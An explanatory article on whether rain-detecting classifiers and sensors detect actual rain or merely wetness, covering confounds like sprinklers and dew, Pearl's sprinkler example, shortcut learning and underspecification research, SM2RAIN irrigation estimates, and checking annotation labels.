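# Testing whether a rain classifier detects rain or only wetness

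## What a rain detector senses and what it can mistake for rain

A rain detector is any system that reports whether it is raining, meaning whether drops of water are falling from clouds. Car makers use rain detectors to run windscreen wipers, gardeners connect them to sprinkler systems, and researchers have built them from traffic cameras and from the microphones that ecologists leave in the bush. Each detects a nearby effect of rain, such as a streak across a video frame or a wet patch on glass, and how well it works depends on how rarely other things produce the same effect.

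Many detectors use a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories (here, rain or no rain). An engineer supplies thousands of images labelled "rain" or "no rain", and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal settings until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody specifies what rain looks like, so the (classifier) can come to rely on whatever feature best separates the two sets of images. If that feature is something other than rain, it is a proxy, meaning a feature the classifier responds to instead of what it was built to detect. Wetness is an obvious candidate. Here it means water on a surface (road, soil, glass, the sensor itself), however it got there.

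A confound is a condition other than rain that produces some of the same signs, such as a sprinkler, road spray or a dirty lens. Confounds do most harm when they are rare in the training images and common where the detector is later used. For example, if rain caused every wet road in the training set, wet roads would predict the label "rain" perfectly there, but not on a street with a sprinkler. A spurious correlation is a link like this, which holds in the training data but fails in conditions where the model will be used. A distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

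*The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) explains that statisticians call a correlation spurious when there is no direct causation behind it. The link between rain and wet ground is not spurious by that definition, because rain wets the ground. Machine-learning researchers use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers and found four uses of it, for correlations that are irrelevant to the task, fail on new data, are not ones a human would use, or cause harm. Wet ground is a spurious sign of rain in this looser sense because the correlation can fail on new data. Bell and Wang also conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and mostly reflects what the developer intended. In rain detection, for example, the same response to a sprinkler can be a fault in one device and correct in another.

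### The signs of rain and how detectors sense them

A falling drop moves fast enough to leave a streak on a video frame. Haurum, Bahnsen and Moeslund (2019), in *Is it Raining Outside?*, trace the detection of these streaks to Kshitiz Garg and Shree Nayar, who noted in the early 2000s that a streak is brighter than whatever lies behind it and appears in only one frame. A pixel may therefore belong to a streak if its brightness in one frame exceeds its brightness in the frames just before and just after by at least some threshold *c*. This test assumes that the background barely moves. It also flags a great many pixels that have nothing to do with rain, so methods that start from it need further filtering.

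Bossu, Hautière and Tarel (2011), in *Rain or Snow Detection in Image Sequences*, filter by direction. Drops falling through the same air slant the same way, whereas the streak-like specks that come from noise should point anywhere. The method goes like this:

1. A statistical model of each pixel's usual brightness separates moving things from the fixed scene. Pixels at least *c* brighter than the background become candidates, and the method discards clusters of them that are too small or too large to be streaks.
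2. It treats each remaining cluster as an ellipse and computes the ellipse's angle *θ*, with an uncertainty.
3. It adds the angles up in a histogram with 180 one-degree bins. Each cluster contributes a small bell curve instead of a single count. Longer streaks weigh more, and an uncertain angle spreads over more bins.
4. It fits the histogram with a mixture of a bell curve and a flat line, *y*(*θ*) = *Π* · N(*θ* | *μ*, *σ*) + (1 − *Π*) · U(*θ*). The bell curve N, centred on the angle *μ* with spread *σ*, represents rain. The flat part U represents noise, and *Π* is the bell curve's share of the whole.
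5. If the fit is poor, the method reports no rain for that frame. If the fit is good, a filter smooths the estimates from frame to frame, and the method reports rain when *Π* passes a threshold, which Haurum and colleagues set at 0.40 when they rebuilt the method.

None of these steps checks for clouds or distinguishes rain from snow. A sprinkler throws bright, fast drops that travel in roughly the same direction within a small patch of the picture, so it should raise *Π* much as a shower does, though a head whose jets fan out widely might scatter the angles enough to avoid detection. This is a prediction from the method's design. Haurum and colleagues found that the method performed close to chance on traffic cameras in Aalborg, but they did not film a sprinkler.

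Weather instruments can also mistake other water for rain. A laser disdrometer shines a sheet of light through open air and registers each drop that crosses it. A tipping-bucket gauge funnels water into a small seesaw that tips after every 0.2 mm of rainfall. Both will record spray from a garden hose as rain.

**Drops on glass.** Most automatic wipers depend on an infrared sensor behind the rear-view mirror. A lamp shines into the windscreen at an angle, and the outer surface, when dry, reflects the light back to a photodiode. Melexis, which makes such sensors, puts the dry reflection at 100%. A drop on the outside redirects some of the light, so less returns and the control unit starts the wipers. The reference page *Rain Sensor* (2026) notes that the unit responds to a change in reflection and does not measure rainfall as a weather station would. Anything else that alters the reflection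 can therefore upset it, and the page lists dirt, ice, wax and damaged glass. Autodoc's *What are car rain sensors good for* adds insect stains and bird droppings, and says that cracks and dried dirt can start the wipers in dry weather. Autodoc is a car parts retailer and not a strong source, but the mechanism is plausible. Sunlight can also cause false wipes. Melexis describes them on roundabouts, where the sun moves quickly across the windscreen as the car turns.

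Other windscreen sensors have different confounds. Clemson University's *Automotive Electronics* describes metal plates whose capacitance (their ability to hold electric charge) changes when droplets lie near them, and a vibrating element that responds to the frequencies of drops striking the windscreen. Dew could change the plates' capacitance but should not affect the vibrating element, because it forms without striking the windscreen.

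A camera behind the windscreen can do the same job, as in Tesla's cars. Such a camera usually focuses on the road, so a drop on the glass appears as a blur coloured by the scene behind it, which makes individual drops hard to pick out. A classifier can instead use whole-image statistics, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour saturation, but a greasy windscreen also lowers sharpness and a dull sky also lowers brightness.

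The cheapest detectors respond only to wetness. In the most common kind of garden rain sensor, according to the Irrigation Association's *Rain Sensors*, an absorbent disc swells when it gets wet and trips a switch that stops the sprinklers. The disc shrinks as it dries, and watering can resume. Other models weigh the water they collect or use probes to find its level. A conductive grid is simpler still. Water bridges the gap between two bare metal tracks and lets a current through. All of these lag behind the weather. For example, a disc that is still damp an hour after a shower keeps the sprinklers off. A camera pointed at a road has the same problem, because asphalt stays dark and shiny after the rain has stopped.

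In *Detection of Rain in Acoustic Recordings of the Environment*, Ferroudj, Truskinger and colleagues (2014) trained classifiers on 998 five-second audio clips from bushland on the edge of Brisbane. On a spectrogram, which plots pitch against time, rain appears as a general rise in background noise and as thin vertical lines where single drops hit the recorder's housing. Cicadas could be mistaken for rain because their chorus is also continuous, but it stays between about 2 and 4 kHz, while a drop on the housing sounds across a broad range of pitches. A decision tree, which classifies clips through a series of yes-or-no questions, used five measures of how sound energy spreads over time and pitch to separate heavy rain from everything else with 93% accuracy.

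A classifier that always answered "no" would have scored 76%, because only 244 of the clips held heavy rain and the 17 clips of light rain counted as non-rain. One of the five measures tracks how much the loudness at each pitch changes from moment to moment. Ferroudj and colleagues expected it to be low for rain, but also for wind and aeroplane engines, so those two are likely confounds for that measure. A hose spraying the housing would presumably leave the same vertical lines as rain, but none of the seven classes of clip included one.

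The table below lists the common confounds against the four signs. The entries are deduced from how the sensors work, and no single study has tested all of these combinations.

| Confound | Streaks in the air | Drops on glass | Wet surface | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler or hose | Yes | Yes, within reach | Yes | Yes |
| Car wash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Road spray | Often, as drops or mist | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a windscreen |
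| Dew | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Snowmelt | Only as drips | Only as drips | Yes | Only as drips |
| Insects | Possibly, in flight near the lens | Stains can pass for drops | No | A chorus can resemble steady rain |
| Dirt | No | Marks can pass for drops | No | No |

### Wetness, falling water and rain

A rain detector might track wetness, falling water, or water falling from clouds. Dew and sprinklers both produce water without rain, but they test different possibilities, because dew produces only wetness, while a sprinkler also produces falling water that doesn't come from a cloud.

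The easiest test scene to collect is a wet road after the rain has stopped. A detector that looks for streaks of falling water and ignores the road surface will correctly report no rain in this scene every time, and its owner may conclude that it detects rain. But the test only rules out that the detector tracks wetness. The same detector would report rain if a sprinkler were running in front of the camera, because it responds to falling water from any source.

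A detector needs information beyond the individual drops to tell a sprinkler from a rain shower. A sprinkler wets one lawn rather than both sides of the street, throws its water upward before it falls, and often runs under a blue sky. A camera with a wide view could detect these differences. An infrared sensor that monitors a few square centimetres of windscreen cannot, even with better training.

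Whether that counts as a defect depends on what the detector is for. A driver who passes a sprinkler or is hit by spray from a lorry needs clear glass, so the wipers should run. Most drivers would prefer the wipers to stay still inside a car wash, however, so even a wiper control should not respond to all water on the glass. A weather record should show no rain in any of these cases. The same hardware can serve both uses. *An optical sensor used to measure rainfall (Hydreon)*, from the European Geosciences Union, shows an infrared sensor of the kind that runs wipers being used as a rain gauge. Each reading corresponds to a set amount of water, and more frequent readings mean heavier rain. Under a sprinkler, the same output that would correctly run the wipers would make the gauge record false rainfall.

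For some other uses, a detector should arguably respond to sprinklers as well as rain. Haurum and colleagues wanted to know when to switch on software that removes rain streaks from surveillance video, because the software degrades the picture when there are no streaks. Streaks from a sprinkler arguably should count for that purpose. Ferroudj and colleagues wanted to help ecologists skip recordings too noisy for hearing birds, and a hose drumming on the recorder spoils a recording as thoroughly as a storm does. A garden rain sensor, by contrast, should ignore sprinklers. If its own sprinklers can wet the disc, the system will shut itself off soon after it starts, on a dry day when the lawn needs water. The first thing to settle about any detector is therefore whether its users want it to report rain under a sprinkler. In the rest of this discussion, the target is actual rain, and a report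 of rain under a sprinkler is an error.

### Pearl's sprinkler

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has long used rain and a sprinkler to show how evidence for one cause affects the probability of another. He represents them in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability that depends on its causes. In the version in his textbook chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the season affects both the chance of rain and the use of the sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. Pearl and Russell (2010) spell out the inference in *Bayesian Networks*. Seeing wet pavement makes both rain and the sprinkler more likely. Then seeing that the sprinkler is on makes rain less likely again, a step called "explaining away".

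Pearl's network comes without numbers, but the arithmetic is easy with a simpler network from Goldwater's lecture *Cognitive Modeling*. It leaves out the season and assumes that the grass is wet if and only if it rained or the sprinklers were on. Suppose that it rains on 20% of nights and that the sprinklers run on 10%, independently of the rain.

- The grass stays dry only if neither happens, which has probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. So the grass is wet with probability 0.28.
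- Rain always wets the grass, so the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.20 / 0.28, or about 0.71.
- By the same reasoning the probability that the sprinkler ran is 0.10 / 0.28, or about 0.36. (The two add up to more than 1 because on some nights both happen.)
- Now someone reports that the sprinkler ran. The grass would be wet in any case, so its wetness no longer carries any information about rain, and the probability of rain returns to 0.20.

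The probability of rain returning to exactly 0.20 depends on rain and the sprinkler being independent. In Pearl's version, a running sprinkler also suggests a dry season, which lowers the probability of rain below its starting value. If a perfect rain sensor keeps the sprinkler off whenever it rains, the probability of rain is zero when the sprinkler is running.

Other sources of water further weaken wet grass as evidence of rain. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, mentions that morning dew or a firefighting helicopter might also wet the lawn. If dew wets the grass on one night in ten, independently of rain and the sprinkler, wet grass raises the probability of rain only to 0.57. Knowing that the sprinkler stayed off raises it to 0.71, whereas without dew rain would be certain. Pearl also imagines a tent over the lawn, which keeps the grass dry when it rains.

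Lecture slides from UC Davis show how two rules that are sensible alone can lead to a wrong inference when combined. The first is that if the sprinkler was on last night, the grass will probably be wet this morning. The second is that if the grass is wet this morning, it probably rained last night. Together, they make a running sprinkler evidence of rain, when it should be evidence against it. A classifier that has learned to report rain from wetness makes the same mistake. To avoid it, the classifier needs input showing the sprinkler, the blue sky or the dry pavement opposite, and a rule that uses that input. A moisture sensor in the lawn has no such input, and the best it can do is 0.71.

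In the simple garden, without the dew, a detector that reported rain whenever the grass was wet would still be right on 92% of nights. It would be wrong on the other 8%, when the sprinkler ran and no rain fell.

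## Why a model trained to find rain may learn wetness

The garden detector that reported rain whenever the grass was wet was right on 92% of nights, and training selects a classifier by this kind of score. The labels record only whether it was raining, not which features of the image indicate rain. If two rules give the same answer on every training image, they get the same score, so the data gives no reason to prefer the rule the engineer intended.

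Here is an invented set of 10,000 frames from a traffic camera:

| | Raining | Not raining |
|---|---|---|
| Wet ground | 1,900 | 300 |
| Dry ground | 100 | 7,700 |

The 100 frames of rain on dry ground come from the first minutes of showers. The 300 wet frames without rain show drying roads, a street sweeper at work or a sprinkler on the roadside grass.

In the 9,600 frames other than those 400, the ground is wet exactly when it is raining. On these frames, a classifier that detects falling drops without error scores 100%, and so does one that follows the rule "wet means rain". Both would still score 100% if a million more frames of the same kind were added.

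With the 400 frames included again, the rule "wet means rain" is right on 1,900 + 7,700 = 9,600 frames, or 96%. It is wrong on all 300 wet frames without rain and all 100 frames of rain on dry ground. A classifier that always answered "no rain" would score 80%, so 96% looks like skill at detecting rain.

The classifier that looks for drops now scores higher on the data, but only by four points. If drops are hard to see and it reads them correctly in only 95% of frames, the wetness rule scores higher. Mislabelled wet scenes can also reverse the lead. If someone had labelled the 300 wet frames as rain, "wet means rain" would score 99% and a perfect rain detector only 97%.

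The usual safeguard is to hold back a random part of the data and score the classifier on it. A random fifth of this set would contain about 380 frames of rain on wet ground, 20 of rain on dry ground, 60 of wet ground without rain and 1,540 of dry ground without rain. The wetness rule gets 1,920 of these 2,000 frames right, which is again 96%. Because a random split has about the same proportions as the whole set, it can expose a classifier that has memorised its training frames but not one that has learned wetness. A random split can also overstate a classifier's accuracy. *Forecast of Winter Precipitation Type Based on Machine Learning Method* warns that random validation samples create an "illusion" of better performance, because they may come from the same spells of weather as the training samples. Frames taken a minute apart in one storm would have the same effect.

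The rule is 96% accurate only while wet ground without rain stays rare. Suppose we move the same camera to a street where sprinklers wet the road in half of all dry-weather frames. If it still rains in 20% of frames and the ground is wet in 95% of those, the rule's accuracy falls to 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59. A decision rule like this one, which scores well on familiar data by relying on a spurious correlation, is called a shortcut.

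### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the tie between rules a general name. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. In symbols, the risk of a classifier *f* is its average loss on data from the training distribution P:

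R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)],

where *X* is the input, *Y* the label and ℓ a penalty for wrong answers. Many classifiers may have a risk close to the lowest achievable. This does no harm if they all behave alike elsewhere, but the pipeline cannot tell them apart if they don't, and which one it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that start the training.

One of their examples uses a standard epidemic model rather than a neural network. The model has a transmission rate *β* and an average infectious period *D*. In the early weeks, infections grow exponentially at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, so we can estimate only that difference from early case counts. Many pairs of values fit the early data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. Similarly, if rain and wet ground always appear together in the training frames, a classifier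 can fit those frames equally well by detecting either one.

D'Amour and colleagues then measured the effect in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the same photographs with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

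Their medical example is closer to a network of traffic cameras. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random starting values. They then tested the copies on a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera type than on the standard test. Two copies assigned probabilities almost identically on the four familiar camera types but quite differently on the new one.

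A classifier can become a wetness detector through underspecification or through what D'Amour and colleagues call structural failure, in which using the spurious feature improves accuracy on the training data. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which appeared around lesions that doctors had already judged to be cancerous. Because the ink reflected the doctors' judgement, the best-scoring classifier had to use it.

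The 10,000 frames can produce a structural failure too. Suppose the classifier that reads drops correctly in 95% of frames makes errors equally often in all four groups, and now reports rain only when it detects drops and the ground is wet. It correctly classifies 1,805 of the 1,900 frames of rain on wet ground, 285 of the 300 wet frames without rain and all 7,700 dry frames without rain, for a total of 97.9%. That is better than using drops alone (95%) or wetness alone (96%). But it misses all 100 frames of rain on dry ground, and it still reports rain when a sprinkler supplies both drops and wet ground.

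Training copies of the classifier from different seeds can help distinguish the two kinds of failure. If the failure is structural, the copies should share the same defect, but if it comes from underspecification, they should disagree about whether a scene with a sprinkler shows rain. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because every copy may have learned wetness.

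### Predictivity and availability

Across random seeds, networks tend to learn some features rather than others. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this tendency with two quantities. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training label, and availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input. In the 10,000 frames, wetness has a predictivity of 0.96. Its availability is harder to measure, but it is probably higher than that of falling rain, because a wet road darkens thousands of neighbouring pixels, while a falling drop leaves a streak a few pixels wide that is gone by the next frame.

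Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which they could vary the two quantities separately. The design was as follows:

1. Each example had a label of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a core feature *z*_c and a shortcut feature *z*_s. The sign of each number matched the label with a set probability, which is its predictivity. For the core feature this was 0.9, and for the shortcut it was 0.9 or lower.
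2. They multiplied each number by an amplification *α* and spread it over 100 input values: *x* = *α*_s *w*_s *z*_s + *α*_c *w*_c *z*_c, where *w*_s and *w*_c are random directions. Raising the ratio *α*_s/*α*_c, to as much as 64, made the shortcut easier to pick up without making it more informative.
3. They trained networks on 3,200 examples and had them classify 900 new points that covered all combinations of the two features evenly.
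4. They measured how far a network's decisions followed the shortcut instead of the core feature, and subtracted the same measure for a statistically optimal classifier. The result, the shortcut bias, runs from −1 to +1. The subtraction matters because the two features were correlated, so even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive. One network illustrated in the paper had a bias of 0.53. Deeper networks were more biased than shallower ones, and networks with nonlinear units were more biased than linear networks.

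Hermann and colleagues also derived the trade-off for a simplified network with two layers and ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. Such a network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

*a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂.

Here *a* is a feature's availability, and *μ* is how far its average lies from zero in each class, which rises with predictivity. A predictivity of 0.90 corresponds to a *μ* of about 1.28, and 0.85 to about 1.04. By this formula, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time overtakes a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as available. The derivation relies on several approximations, so the ratio is not a reliable estimate for a real camera, but it does suggest that a modest advantage in availability can be enough for a less predictive shortcut to overtake the core feature.

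In images, a feature's availability depends partly on its size. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features and trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to classify the pictures. The network was biased towards the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. They found a similar effect in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. The more reliably the background predicted the type of bird in training, the worse the network did on birds in front of the wrong background, and the drop was much larger than for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing the background's colour all helped. By analogy, cropping the road out of a traffic camera's picture should make wetness less available, though a classifier could then rely on the grey sky.

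*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) later reported that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label, so the two quantities are not fully separate.

Researchers have also revised their view of which features networks learn most easily. Hermann and colleagues cite the common finding that image networks classify by texture where people use shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn, instead of setting them against each other. They found that convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet) rely mainly on local shape. Models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and medical ones on colour. A general rule is therefore not enough to assume that a road-camera classifier uses the shine of the asphalt.

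*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) does point towards wetness. Its networks learned from a few low-frequency components of an image, which are broad, gradual changes in brightness. They did so even though the high-frequency components, which carry fine detail, predicted the label better. The darkening of a wet road is mostly a broad change, while a rain streak is fine detail. However, none of these studies trained a network on rain.

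### Counterexamples and the amount of data

Only the 400 awkward frames count against the wetness rule, so it matters how many such frames a network needs before it learns to detect rain instead. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the share of such counterexamples in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid a texture pattern over small photographs from ten classes and set the probability that the pattern matched the photograph's class. They then trained simple classifiers on fixed image features from seven sources, ranging from raw pixels to large pretrained networks. They tested the classifiers on images whose pattern followed the training correlation and on images whose pattern belonged to the wrong class.

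| How often the pattern matched the class in training | Accuracy when the correlation holds | Accuracy when the pattern is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 50.8% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 11.4% |

The score on familiar data rises as the classifier becomes less able to recognise the object, so an engineer who watched only that score would think the classifier was improving. Most of the collapse in recognition comes between 75% and 100%. This suggests that a minority of counterexamples can prevent much of it, although Park and colleagues did not test a value near the 96% of the rain example. Degrading the images while leaving the pattern predictive did not help. Accuracy with the wrong pattern was 5.6%, so a blurrier camera would presumably not stop a rain classifier from learning wetness.

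Park and colleagues also trained whole networks and found that the benefit of good data can vanish quickly. Networks that first saw patterns at chance level scored 30.5% on images with the wrong pattern. After one further pass through images with perfectly matched patterns, they scored 4.7%, and after 48 passes, zero. Retraining a rain classifier on ordinary footage could likewise erase what it had learned from a careful mix of wet scenes.

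Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, ask how the choice depends on the amount of data. They treat learning as compression, in which the best rule is the one that allows the shortest description of the labels. The length in bits has two parts:

total cost = L(*p*) + *N* × (average bits per label that rule *p* leaves unexplained).

L(*p*) is the length of the rule's description, which doesn't depend on the number of examples, *N*. A more accurate rule takes longer to describe than a simple one, but it slightly shortens the description of every example, so the total is shorter once *N* is large enough.

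Across the 10,000 frames, someone who knows only whether the ground is wet still needs an average of about 0.20 bits per frame to record whether it was raining, or about 2,000 bits in total. A rule that detects rain perfectly needs no extra bits. The rain rule therefore gives the shorter total description if describing the rule itself takes no more than about 2,000 bits beyond the wetness rule. With 100,000 frames in the same proportions, that limit rises to about 20,000 bits. But if the 400 frames in which rain and wet ground don't match are removed, wetness predicts rain perfectly, and no number of extra frames like the remaining ones would justify the more complicated rule. Extra footage helps only if it includes more of these mismatches.

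Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones and the digit's colour offered a shortcut. They predicted the training set size at which a network would switch from one feature to another, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.976 with the actual sizes. They also found that more data could make the networks rely less on the digit. Each image carried a small watermark that revealed which group of data it came from, and with enough examples the networks learned these complicated patterns. A rain classifier trained on a great deal of footage might likewise learn to recognise individual cameras and how often it rains at each.

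Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, describe a case in which balancing the data, the standard remedy for shortcuts, backfired. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to determine whether the sum of five whole numbers was odd or even. The shortcut was to check whether the largest number was odd or even. When the shortcut gave the right answer for 90% of training examples, networks with two layers and two attention heads learned the true rule in 77% of runs. When it was right for 50%, no better than chance, they never did. One-layer networks showed the opposite trend. With a single attention head, their success rate fell from 33% to zero as the shortcut became more reliable.

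Chou and Hoang suggest that a network which has learned the shortcut gets most examples right and has little more to learn from them. The remaining 10% then dominate further training, and a network with enough capacity reorganises to fit them. Their measurements are consistent with this but do not establish the cause. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs found the true rule at some point, but 15 of those later fell back to performing about as well as the shortcut.

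Park and colleagues' results are the better guide for a rain camera because they used photographs and a visual cue. The true rule in Chou and Hoang's puzzle is unusually hard to find. Still, the puzzle results are a reason not to assume that a 50–50 mix of wet scenes is always best. They also suggest that a very small classifier, such as one that has to fit on a wiper's control chip, might keep using the shortcut when a larger one would not.

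### A cue the model ignores and a cue the input lacks

A detector that scores 96% on the 10,000 frames may be ignoring evidence of rain, or its input may contain none. Camera frames show rain streaks, so a camera-based detector that behaves like the wetness rule is ignoring useful evidence. A moisture sensor in the verge, like the one in the lawn, measures only wetness, so it can't score above 96%.

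A network may contain information about a cue that has no effect on its answers. In a well-known 2020 test, Shah and colleagues joined a picture of a handwritten 0 to one of a car, and a handwritten 1 to one of a truck, so that either half was enough to identify the class. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicle did not change the answer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the most important components inside such networks do generally respond to the vehicle. If rain classifiers are similar, one that answers by wetness may still carry information about falling drops, which a probe (a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity) could test for.

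A model can't learn to detect a cue that its input lacks. Jennings, Collins, Hatchett and their co-authors ran into this limit in *Machine learning shows a limit to rain-snow partitioning accuracy* (2025), when they tried to tell rain from snow using near-ground weather measurements such as air temperature and humidity. They trained three kinds of model, including a neural network, on two datasets, one of which held nearly 18 million observations. On that larger dataset, the best model, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees that vote), was right 93.7% of the time. A single threshold of 0.5°C on the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, was right 93.1% of the time. The team had expected machine learning to win easily, according to *When Big Data Isn't Enough*, their own account of the work.

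The models failed where the older methods did, mostly between 0°C and 4°C. In that range, rain and snow occur under nearly identical conditions at ground level, and accuracy was lower at temperatures where those conditions overlapped more. Jennings and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop refining methods that use only these measurements and add new kinds of data, such as volunteers' reports of what they see outside.

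The same is true of a windscreen sensor that gives the same readings for a sprinkler and a shower. If the readings differ but the classifier still confuses the two, better training data may be enough to fix the problem.

### SM2RAIN and the irrigation it reads as rain

Some detectors infer rain from wetness on purpose. SM2RAIN, short for "soil moisture to rain", estimates rainfall from satellite measurements of how wet the soil is, which is useful in places with few rain gauges. It is a formula with a handful of adjustable constants, so its error with irrigation is easy to trace. Filippucci, Brocca and colleagues (2022), in *High-resolution (1 km) satellite rainfall estimation from SM2RAIN applied to Sentinel-1*, start from the water balance of a layer of soil:

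*Z**n* · dSM/d*t* = *p* − *r* − *e* − *g*.

The left side is the rate at which the layer gains water. *Z* is its depth in millimetres, *n* is the share of its volume that consists of pores, and SM is the relative soil moisture, from 0 (dry) to 1 (saturated). On the right, *p* is rainfall, *r* is runoff over the surface, *e* is evaporation and *g* is drainage to deeper soil, all in millimetres per day. During rain, runoff and evaporation are small enough to ignore. Writing *Z*\* for *Zn* and expressing drainage as *a* · SM^*b* gives the working formula:

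*p* = *Z*\* · dSM/d*t* + *a* · SM^*b*.

The constants *a* and *b* describe how quickly water drains through the soil.

Suppose that *Z*\* is 50 mm, *a* is 20 mm per day and *b* is 4, and that soil moisture rises from 0.30 to 0.50 in a day. The first term is 50 × 0.20 = 10 mm. At the day's average moisture of 0.40, the second is 20 × 0.40⁴, or about 0.5 mm. The formula gives 10.5 mm of rain. It would give the same amount if a farmer's sprinklers had caused the rise under a clear sky, because rainfall is the only source of water in the equation.

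Brocca, Tarpanelli and colleagues (2018), in *How much water is used for irrigation?*, turned this error into a measurement. They added irrigation to the balance as a second source of water, kept evaporation in, and subtracted the rainfall that other instruments had recorded. Whatever water remains is their estimate of irrigation:

*i* = *Z*\* · dSM/d*t* + drainage + evaporation − recorded rainfall.

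The constants still need to be calibrated against recorded rainfall, and irrigation could distort the result. On a dry day with the sprinklers running, the soil gets wetter while the gauge reads zero, so fitting to that day would make the constants wrong. Brocca and colleagues therefore calibrated only on days with rain, assuming that nobody irrigates then. They added up the estimates by month and discarded any month in which the estimated irrigation was less than 1.5 times the recorded rainfall, because an amount that small could be an error in the rainfall estimate.

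That threshold explains why the method works poorly in wet places. It can detect 15 mm or more of irrigation in a month with 10 mm of rain, but it would discard 140 mm as noise in a month with 100 mm of rain.

Brocca and colleagues tried the method at nine sites with data from 2014 to 2016. The estimates looked reliable in California, Morocco and Spain, which have long dry spells. The estimated irrigation fell in the right season, and different satellites gave similar results. In Nebraska, where sprinkler irrigation is widespread, the method could not estimate the amount of irrigation because too much rain fell during the irrigation months. In the lower Mississippi basin, which gets about 1,250 mm of rain a year, two of the satellite sensors showed strong irrigation in late summer and two others did not.

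The evidence for the successes is limited too. Almost no field records of irrigation existed for comparison, so the checks were mostly qualitative. The satellites also had a resolution of only about 40 km. At two of the Spanish sites, land chosen because it was not irrigated showed only 30–40% less "irrigation" than the irrigated land nearby, probably because the satellites picked up water from neighbouring fields.

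A higher-resolution satellite sensor may make rainfall estimates worse where fields are irrigated. Filippucci and colleagues applied SM2RAIN to the Po valley in northern Italy using two sensors, one with a resolution of about 25 km and the other 1 km. Over 30-day periods, estimates from the two sensors agreed with rain gauges and radar about equally well on average. The 1 km estimates were worse near the Po and its tributaries, where farmers irrigate many small fields at different times. Filippucci and colleagues suspect that the 1 km sensor detected the irrigation of individual fields, which the 25 km sensor averaged away, but they had no detailed irrigation records to confirm this.

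## Checking the labels and the training images

A classifier learns to report wetness instead of rain if the people who labelled its training images counted wet roads as rain, or took the labels from a gauge that a sprinkler can reach. Testing it with labels from the same source will not reveal the error, because those labels have the same fault. An engineer can find many of these labelling faults before training the classifier.

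### What the annotators counted as rain

"Rainy" can mean that drops are falling, that the street is wet or just that the weather looks bad. The labels in a public driving dataset, such as BDD100K, nuScenes or ACDC, reflect the meaning its annotators used. The engineer should start by checking the annotation guide to see whether a wet road with nothing falling on it counts as rainy, and whether the state of the road has its own label. If each image has only one weather label, drying roads are mixed in with showers or with dry days, and someone has to go through the images again to separate them.

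In *Heuristic Style Transfer for Real-Time, Efficient Weather Attribute Detection*, Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of 503,875 images from 227 public videos, labelled for twelve weather attributes. Precipitation (none, rain, snow or hail), ground condition, road spray, water on the windscreen and the state of the sky are separate attributes, so an annotator can record a wet road when no rain is falling.

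The same dataset also has a broader "weather type" attribute, which is a riskier label. Its options are clear, sunny and clear, rain, snow, fog, two mixtures with fog, and none. Nothing on that list fits an overcast day, so an annotator looking at a wet street under cloud has to pick "clear", "none" or "rain". The precipitation attribute is the better label for a rain detector, and frames where the two attributes disagree are worth checking.

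Light rain is hard to see in a still image, so an annotator may infer it from the shine of the road, even when rain and wetness have separate labels. Ouattara and colleagues had three people label each image and used the majority label, which corrects one person's mistake but not a habit that all three share. If they all infer rain from wet asphalt, they will agree on a label that is sometimes wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 frames, mislabelling the wet scenes made the wetness rule outscore a perfect rain detector.

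One way to check the labels is to sample a few hundred frames with wet ground, some labelled as rain and some not, and compare each label with several seconds of the surrounding video, where falling drops are easier to see. Another is to have someone relabel the frames with the road masked. If many labels change, the annotators were probably relying on the road.

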